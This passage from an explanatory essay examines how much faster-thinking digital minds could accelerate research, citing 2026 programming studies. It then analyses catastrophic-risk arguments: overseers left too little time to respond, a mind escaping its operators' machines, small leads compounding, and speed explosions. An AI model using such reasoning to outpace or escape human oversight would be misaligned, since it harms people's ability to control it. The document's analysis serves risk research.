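The first and fourth factors mostly add waiting time, so they fit Amdahl's law. But missing data and chaos can make a question unanswerable however long anyone thinks about it. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, a faster mind could calculate the forecast sooner but couldn't extend how far ahead it reaches, and even measurements a million times more precise would extend it by only 20 days.

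Even with such capable systems, Amodei expects biology to advance only about ten times faster, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would be a hundredfold acceleration if the 1,000 years of progress took ten years, but the second leaves much less time for experiments that have to follow one another. If a necessary chain of experiments takes three years, it can't be finished in one, whereas in ten years laboratories could complete three such chains in a row and run as many others in parallel as they could afford.

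### Fewer and better experiments

Fast thinkers could reduce the time they spend waiting by designing better experiments, skipping those whose results they could predict, and running more experiments at once. Amodei expects factors other than intelligence to limit progress severely at first, but he expects intelligence to overcome many of these limits over time. For instance, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals.

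To include this in the formula, let *w* be the share of the original waiting time that remains. The total gain is then

1 / ((1 − *p*) × *w* + *p*/*s*).

A mind running at 1,000× would develop the ten-year drug only 1.1× faster if it shortened none of the waits. Development would be 2.2× faster if the mind also halved the waits, and 11× faster if it cut them to a tenth. For tasks like this, nearly all of the possible benefit comes from shortening the waits.

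Faster minds should be willing to think much longer to avoid an experiment. A scientist at normal speed has no reason to think for three days to avoid a one-day test, but at 1,000× those three days of thought take just over four minutes. At that speed, it would be worth thinking for up to 1,000 subjective days to avoid one day in the laboratory, as long as the extra computing cost less than the delay.

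Amodei's best example is the clinical trial. He blames much of the slowness on drugs that barely work, such as the average cancer drug, which extends survival by a few months. Researchers need a large trial to detect a small effect. The number of patients needed is generally proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so a drug that worked ten times as well would need about a hundredth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been possible.

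The vaccines are evidence that *w* can be small, since they show that waits of many years aren't always necessary. They are weaker evidence that a fast mind would make *w* small, because people thinking at normal speed were able to shorten the waits.

Amodei also thinks that many discoveries depend more on insight than on slow experiments. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. A few researchers make a surprisingly large share of major discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. This is a reasonable argument for cleverer researchers, but a weaker one for faster researchers. Biologists spent part of those 25 years doing experiments to find out what CRISPR does, and thinking faster wouldn't have removed that work.

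Nobody can be sure that a bottleneck has no way around it, and some readers thought Amodei was too cautious for that reason. But thought can replace an experiment only when the answer follows from what people already know. Working out a new drug's rare side effects this way would probably require a much better model of the human body, and building that model would take experiments too.

### One fast mind or a thousand slow ones

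One emulation at 1,000× does as many hours of thinking per day as a thousand emulations at 1×. If the job is to check 1,000 contracts that take an hour each, both finish in an hour. If the job is a chain of 1,000 one-hour steps, each of which needs the result of the last, the fast emulation still finishes in an hour. The thousand slow ones need almost six weeks, because only one of them can work at a time.

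Most projects can be only partly divided, and the part that can't be divided limits the gain from extra minds, just as it does for extra processors. Real groups gain even less, because their members spend time explaining things to each other. *Superintelligence 5* points out that companies and governments are slow compared with the people in them. A shop assistant can try to stop a thief immediately, but the company might take months or years to work out a good policy on theft.

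A fast mind could also do a group's work by taking the jobs in turn, so the notes suggest that it should do at least as well as a comparable group at any task. They discuss one possible exception, since a group's members can differ in knowledge and approach, but suggest that a fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

A single fast mind would have trouble doing the work of many specialists. If each of a thousand specialities takes five years to learn, one mind would need 5,000 subjective years to learn them all, or five calendar years at 1,000×. If Hanson is right that minds become too inflexible after a few subjective centuries, it would never finish. It would also have to check its own work, and people often miss their own mistakes. A small team of fast minds with different training would avoid most of these problems.

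Adding more minds may also help less than it appears. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in science and technology and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total hardly changed. The commenter thought scientists could read only a small fraction of the new work. Others replied that the easy discoveries come first. A researcher who studied graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, began with a simple experiment and found each later one substantially harder.

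This is weak evidence, because the commenter hadn't published the counts and "significant" is hard to define consistently over two centuries. But the two explanations have different implications for fast minds. A mind running at 1,000× could read far more of the literature than any person, so a shortage of attention would be much less of a problem. If the remaining discoveries are harder, a fast mind would face the same difficulty as everyone else.

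### A fast dog is still a dog

Amdahl's law assumes that the mind could finish the task at normal speed if it had enough time. This may be false, as Vinge's example of the dog illustrates. A dog that can't understand algebra in ten years won't understand it in ten thousand, so running its mind 1,000 times faster doesn't help.

The example is less convincing for a human mind. Unlike dogs, people can write down their conclusions, invent notation and build on earlier results, and in a few thousand years they went from counting to quantum mechanics with much the same brains. But that progress took a great many people with different ideas and constant contact with the physical world. Nobody knows how far one person could get alone with a thousand years and unlimited paper.

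Customers may also prefer better thinking to faster thinking. In one online debate, a participant expected that for the most complex and valuable decisions, buyers would keep accepting slower AI models to get better answers. Speeds for such work would then settle within a factor of 10 to 100 of a person's. The other side replied that an economy that doubled in size within weeks would need much faster minds to design and build things quickly enough.

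Amdahl's law supports the first view for any decision that depends on slow events. If thinking takes up 90% of a task's time, making it 100× faster speeds up the whole task by 9.2×, and the maximum possible is 10×, so it would make sense to use any further computing to improve quality. The second view assumes that factories and builders have already become far faster, which would shorten the waits and make extra thinking speed more valuable.

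### Evidence from programming in 2026

Nobody has run the same mind at two speeds and compared how soon it finished its work. The closest evidence comes from programmers who use AI, but AI also changes how many workers there are and what they can do.

#### The Bun port

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, describes using Anthropic's Claude model to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

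That makes the project about 33 times faster by the calendar, but the gain seems to have come mainly from running about 64 copies of Claude at once, day and night. If all of them worked throughout, they put in nearly 17,000 hours, compared with about 6,000 hours for three engineers working for a year. Even if only a third of the copies were active at any time, they worked about as many hours as the engineers would have. The copies produced 690 million tokens in total, or about 11 per second each. At Erdil's conversion rate, that is between four and five words a second, roughly twice the speed of a fast typist.

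The project suited this approach because the old program had 1,448 files that different copies could translate at the same time. On 4 May, the first day of commits (saved sets of changes), they added nearly 800,000 lines, though none of it worked yet. They spent most of the remaining time getting the code to compile and pass its tests, including about six days on the full test suite across six kinds of computer.

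Waiting was a constant problem. A single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes. Sumner banned slow commands while the copies were writing code, and later had the compiler run once at the start of each round so that they could work through a list of about 16,000 errors. This is a small example of reorganising a task to reduce waiting.

The year of human work is Sumner's own estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The task was also unusually favourable, since the old program showed exactly what the new one had to do and the tests included over a million checks. Sumner reports that the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic has started using the new version, but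 not his estimate of how long people would have taken.

#### More code, slower reviews

At a company with several hundred engineers, AI raised throughput, but individual changes took longer to finish. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before adding it.

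The company reached the goal in the tenth month, when the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Factors other than AI may have caused part of the rise, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, using coworkers in the same months as a control. Their main estimate was a 1.46× gain, but other methods gave lower estimates, two of which were not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

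Code review became the bottleneck. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and automated review took over much of the work. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 22% longer from first commit to completion than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The labelled pull requests may have tended to be harder changes, so AI may not have caused all of the delay.

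A customer waiting for one particular change could therefore have waited longer, even though the company was making about three times as many changes. Code quality didn't obviously suffer, since developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before. But a count of pull requests doesn't measure how useful the changes were. The company also used AI enthusiastically, with no limit on spending, so most firms would probably gain less.

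#### From code to finished software

The gains shrink further by the time software is finished. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

| Measure | Output with all three generations of AI tools, relative to none |
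|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

AI tools may write longer code, so 17.3 times as many lines doesn't mean that developers programmed 17 times as fast. Commits, a better measure of activity, rose by 180%, while releases of new versions rose by only 30%. More new apps appeared in most of the app stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps didn't increase. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

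Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor replacement for human work such as reviewing. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. In a simple version with two equally important inputs, an unlimited supply of one input would double output at an elasticity of 0.5, but raise it by only 26% at 0.25.

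Human bottlenecks may therefore be tighter than Amdahl's law implies, probably in part because extra code gives reviewers more to do, while the law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same. However, the estimate depends on the model, and developers chose when to adopt AI. It also describes a period when people still did most of the reviewing and releasing. If AI took over those stages too, the bottleneck would move or shrink.

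#### Anthropic's own research

AI research is a useful test because it combines programming with long computer runs, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to use its own models for it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatically accelerating AI research. It also judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

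This is a company's assessment of its own product, and it doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration. It also can't separate the effect of the model's speed from that of its ability. Even a perfect researcher would have to wait for training runs, which would limit the gain, but Anthropic's judgement about its staff suggests that the model couldn't do some of the work however fast it ran.

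## What fast minds would mean for catastrophic risk

A digital mind might help cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, even if it were no cleverer than a person. Writers who worry about speed argue that people could have too little time to respond to a fast mind, that a small lead in speed could grow into a large lead in technology, and that fast minds could speed up the research that makes minds faster.

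Speed doesn't make a mind hostile, however. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of their 2008 blog posts, Yudkowsky points out that a mind far more powerful than any other could still treat people well. So each argument holds only if the mind, or whoever controls it, also wants something harmful.

### Too little time to respond

The argument about response time assumes that a fast mind could carry out a harmful plan within hours or days, that people would need longer to notice and agree on what to do, and that nothing else would stop the plan in the meantime.

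Over a 48-hour weekend, a mind running at 10× human speed would experience 20 days, one at 100× would experience 200 days, and one at 1,000,000× would experience nearly 5,500 years. Institutions need far longer than a weekend to respond. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn that regulators, courts and legislatures might fall behind if AI capabilities grew very quickly, a worry they trace partly to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They add that sudden gains would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

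People already can't read everything a fast AI system writes. The Cerebras system produced 1,500 tokens a second in 2025, and keeping up with it would take roughly 150 to 280 people reading continuously, depending on how many words each token is worth. People could check samples instead, or have another program flag suspicious passages, though the second option would mean relying on that program.

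In a direct contest, a much smaller advantage can be enough to win. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which a trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors because it sees what the person is about to throw. The first to move wins these contests, but most routes to a catastrophe would take many different actions. According to the essay, a smarter opponent can also make up for being much slower.

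The main objection is that thinking is only part of most attacks. A mind building a weapon would have to order materials, wait for them and test the result. At 1,000×, a two-day delivery would last more than five subjective years, but everyone else would still have two days to notice the order. This objection is strong for weapons, but it is weak for attacks on computers because a digital mind could plan and carry them out with hardly any physical delay.

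For technologies in between, there is little evidence either way. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, argues that researchers should estimate how long an advanced AI would take to develop particular technologies, and says almost nobody is doing so.

Defenders could also use fast minds. If a bank's security system thinks as fast as the attacker, its staff's slowness matters much less. But the staff would have to let the system act without asking them first, since at 1,000× a five-minute wait for approval would give the attacker three and a half subjective days. They would also have to trust the system, which might be difficult if it had the same flaws as the attacker.

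Operators have a simpler defence while a mind stays on their machines, because they can limit its speed or pause it whenever nobody is watching. The argument is therefore most worrying when a mind has escaped to other computers, or when its operators don't want to give up the advantages of speed.

### How a small lead could grow

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. At the normal pace of research, that lead amounts to three months of progress. If research at both companies became ten times faster, the rival would still reach each stage three months later, but in those three months the leader would make as much progress as it would in two and a half years at the normal pace. At 100×, it would make 25 years' worth.

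*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that such a widening gap would make it more likely that one AI developer ends up with most of the power. Cunningham and colleagues raise the same concern about companies and countries. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that small advantages compound quickly, and that an AI might gain a decisive advantage by being much better in only one or two respects. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, who used better technology and planning to dominate much larger populations. This example is weak evidence about speed, because the conquistadors didn't think any faster than the people they conquered, and disease and local allies helped them greatly.

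A lead becomes dangerous only if the leader keeps its discoveries to itself and turns them into power before anyone catches up. Hanson doubted this would happen. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool that secretly improves its own tools, using each version to build the next, until it can dominate most industries. He thought such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had lasted long enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

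The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer whose team built tools to help it build better tools. In 1968, Engelbart gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. His team was years ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

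Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far a leader can get ahead. Leads are larger where a few crucial choices determine a product's quality, or where winning once makes it easier to win again. They are smaller where information leaks, competitors share standards, or companies depend on each other for supplies. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, while the winners in farming and industry were much less extreme. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in farming and industry.

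Yudkowsky agreed with these conditions but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or design. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Better software didn't change the brains of Engelbart's engineers, whereas an AI could redesign the system that does its thinking. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would accumulate advantages any more than teams of people with tools.

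High speed would weaken Hanson's argument about leaks. If a discovery takes a month to reach competitors, a leader running at 100× would have more than eight subjective years to build on it. A fast team could also work out many of the small insights by itself, but not those that come from watching customers use a product.

Hanson's point about suppliers is stronger. A company with very fast minds would need enormous amounts of hardware and electricity, so chipmakers and power companies would share in its gains and could refuse to supply it. Rivals could also buy the same chips. His case is therefore strong if several organisations can run fast minds, because each could use a leak as quickly as the leader could. It is much weaker if only one organisation can run them.

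*When Is “Soon”?*, a post on Hanson's blog, argues in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers that if successive generations of minds overlap and have comparable power, they may be able to manage their conflicts as human generations do, even when change is much faster. The post accepts that this would probably fail if a single machine with unpredictable values took over the world without warning.

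### Fast minds that build faster minds

The simplest version of this feedback is the speed explosion that Solomonoff described and Chalmers later analysed, in which digital researchers keep designing faster computers and moving onto them. Suppose each doubling of speed takes them two subjective years. The first doubling takes two years of outside time, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years.

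On this model, the first ten doublings, to about 1,000×, would take almost all of the four years. The next ten, to about 1,000,000×, would take a day and a half. *Can Intelligence Explode?* distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, in which minds become cleverer, and compares what participants and outside observers might experience. Solomonoff's researchers would notice nothing unusual, because each doubling would still take them two subjective years, while people outside would see progress accelerate.

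The conclusion holds only if every step speeds up. Suppose a factory needs three months to make each new generation of chips, however fast the designers think. The first ten doublings would then take six and a half years and the next ten another two and a half. Speed would still be increasing sixteenfold a year at the end, but people would have years to respond instead of a day and a half. Real chip design also needs more labour and capital for each improvement, and chips will eventually reach physical limits.

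*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* extends this point to AI research in general. Growth can approach infinity within a finite time only if the time for one round of improvement falls towards zero quickly enough. Some rounds, such as rewriting the software that manages an AI model, take seconds but improve only a small part of the system. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The essay describes a plausible path in which progress accelerates for a time, continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off.

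#### When the feedback sustains itself

AI research can speed up even if digital minds run no faster, because researchers can also make AI more capable or run more copies of it. Cunningham and colleagues model this wider process, in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable and those systems help find better algorithms. But each discovery tends to make the next one harder. Without extra staff or computing power, progress accelerates only if each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires.

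Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether this is happening in three steps.

1. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing an AI system needs to reach a given level of capability, has roughly tripled each year, and so has the research effort behind it. A 10% gain in efficiency must therefore bring about 10% more research effort to keep progress steady.
2. A 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI.
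3. For 0.6 points to bring 10% more research effort, each full point has to bring about 15% more.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current gain per point from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 comes to about 9% per point. At that rate, a 10% gain in efficiency brings about 5.5% more research effort, little more than half of what is needed. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

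Two of the inputs make the loop look stronger than it is. People probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and a gain on their own tasks is larger than the gain for research as a whole, which also depends on computing power. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent points may have been worth more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the loop in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips.

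In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that a measurement over one period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion later. Outside forecasters were fairly sceptical in August 2025. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

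#### What could break the loop

The most common objection is that good ideas become harder to find. According to a summary of David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, this is one of his main reasons for doubting that machine intelligence could become many times greater than a person's within months or years. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation already allows for ideas becoming harder to find at the historical rate, so the objection applies to it only if the difficulty rises faster in future.

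Experiments could be a tighter limit. If AI researchers need to test their ideas by training models, extra thinking won't help much without extra chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well thinking can substitute for experiments, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

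Fast minds and numerous minds would face different limits. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test several improvements in turn. AI experiments also involve steps that must happen in sequence. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances can shorten each experiment.

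Trammell concludes that an explosion depends partly on how quickly researchers get better at dividing up their work. If that ability grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it grows more slowly, the explosion is slower or may not happen at all. A faster mind would avoid some of the problems of coordinating many researchers but would still have to wait for its experiments.

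A self-sustaining acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think the most likely near-term case is rapid progress in work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, with much slower progress elsewhere. That would aid cyberattacks more than the development of weapons that need laboratory work. Politics could also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

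### How much speed each claim needs

| Claim | Speed-up required |
|---|---|
| A machine wins a contest of reactions | Slightly more than 1× |
| A decade of research takes one year | 10× for the whole research process |
| A three-month lead becomes worth 25 years of progress | 100× for the whole research process |
| An attacker gets 200 days to plan over a weekend | 100× for thinking |
| A mind does a thousand years of thinking in a day | 365,000× for thinking |
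| A captive has four months to answer a ten-second remark | 1,000,000× for thinking |

Only the most dramatic claims depend on a speed-up close to a million-fold. These include Vinge's prisoner, who has years to think between its guards' decisions, and a mind that does centuries of planning before anyone notices. The overall case for concern is almost as strong without them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that a tenfold acceleration of AI research, with no runaway feedback, would bring many of the dangers, because society would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

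The claims about research at 10× and 100× are demanding in a different way, because they require experiments, manufacturing and decisions to speed up along with thinking. By Amdahl's law, however fast thinking became, research could not be ten times faster if waiting still took more than a tenth of the original time.

### Fast copies of trusted people

Emulations might reduce the risk from other digital minds. If engineers could copy a widely trusted person, the copies would start with human values. They could spend years of subjective time on AI safety while only months passed outside, or supervise AI systems too fast for ordinary people to follow. A more ambitious plan would gradually enhance an emulation, in the hope that a superhuman mind that began as a person would stay on humanity's side.

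Emulations could also add to the danger. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, considered whether they could cause a sudden jump in capability. The first project with a working emulation could copy its best engineers, run the copies as fast as possible and have them improve the technology. Even if the people it copied meant well, they would gain great power while losing touch with everyone else.

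The 2026 analysis behind the 5× speed estimate argues that neither the hopes nor the fears are likely to matter, because emulation would arrive too late. Schons, who worked on *State of Brain Emulation*, guessed that tens of billions of dollars might produce the first human emulation by the late 2040s, though it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The 2026 analysis forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10.

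Advanced AI could speed up the remaining work, but much of it is physical. The analysis breaks it down as follows.

| Stage | Time with help from advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months |
| Scanning and emulating a mouse brain as a test | 2 to 4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

Most of these stages have to happen in order, and lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. The analysis estimates that the whole process would take about six months if nearly everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. If the dangerous period lasts only a few months, emulations would not be ready in time.

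Emulations would also be scarce. If each needed 20,000 GPUs, 1% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2026 could run about 20 of them. Running at up to five times human speed, they would together do no more thinking than 100 people who never slept, and they would cost far more.

An emulation might not be trustworthy either. The scan would destroy the brain, so the volunteer would have to accept death in the hope that the copy worked. Small chemical changes, such as those caused by antidepressants or lack of sleep, can alter mood, memory and personality. If the program's learning rules were slightly wrong, the copy might behave normally for a minute and then drift away from the original over weeks. Researchers would need to test such a mind for a long time before they could safely put it in charge of anything.

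The counterargument is convincing if AI development continues at anything like its present pace, but weaker if governments agree to a long global pause in AI, which would give emulation time to catch up. In the analysis, the chance of a pause in which emulations prove useful is about 1%, the product of two guesses of 10%. That figure is too speculative to settle the question, but emulation could matter most during such a pause.

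### Could emulation research hasten dangerous AI?

Some critics think emulation research would increase catastrophic risk long before it produced an emulation. To copy a brain, researchers would first have to understand parts of it, such as how neurons learn. AI companies could use that knowledge without copying any particular person, so it would probably lead to more powerful AI before it led to a trustworthy human copy. On this view, a project that stopped before it fully succeeded would have done only harm.

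A secret project would find it very hard to keep its partial results from leaking, because the work would take many years and many kinds of specialist. Researchers might train artificial networks to replace the parts of the brain they didn't understand. The resulting mind might work well, but the more it relied on these substitutes, the less reason there would be to expect it to share the original person's values.

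The 2026 analysis estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to current AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. This is reassuring about modest projects, but a breakthrough in understanding how brains learn could bring AGI forward by much more than an average based on past research suggests.

The risk also depends on what researchers study. A map of the brain's connections reveals less about how the brain learns than a working model of how synapses change does, so mapping is probably safer to pursue. But an emulation built from a map alone couldn't form new memories, so it would be of little use for the years of safety research supporters of emulation have in mind.
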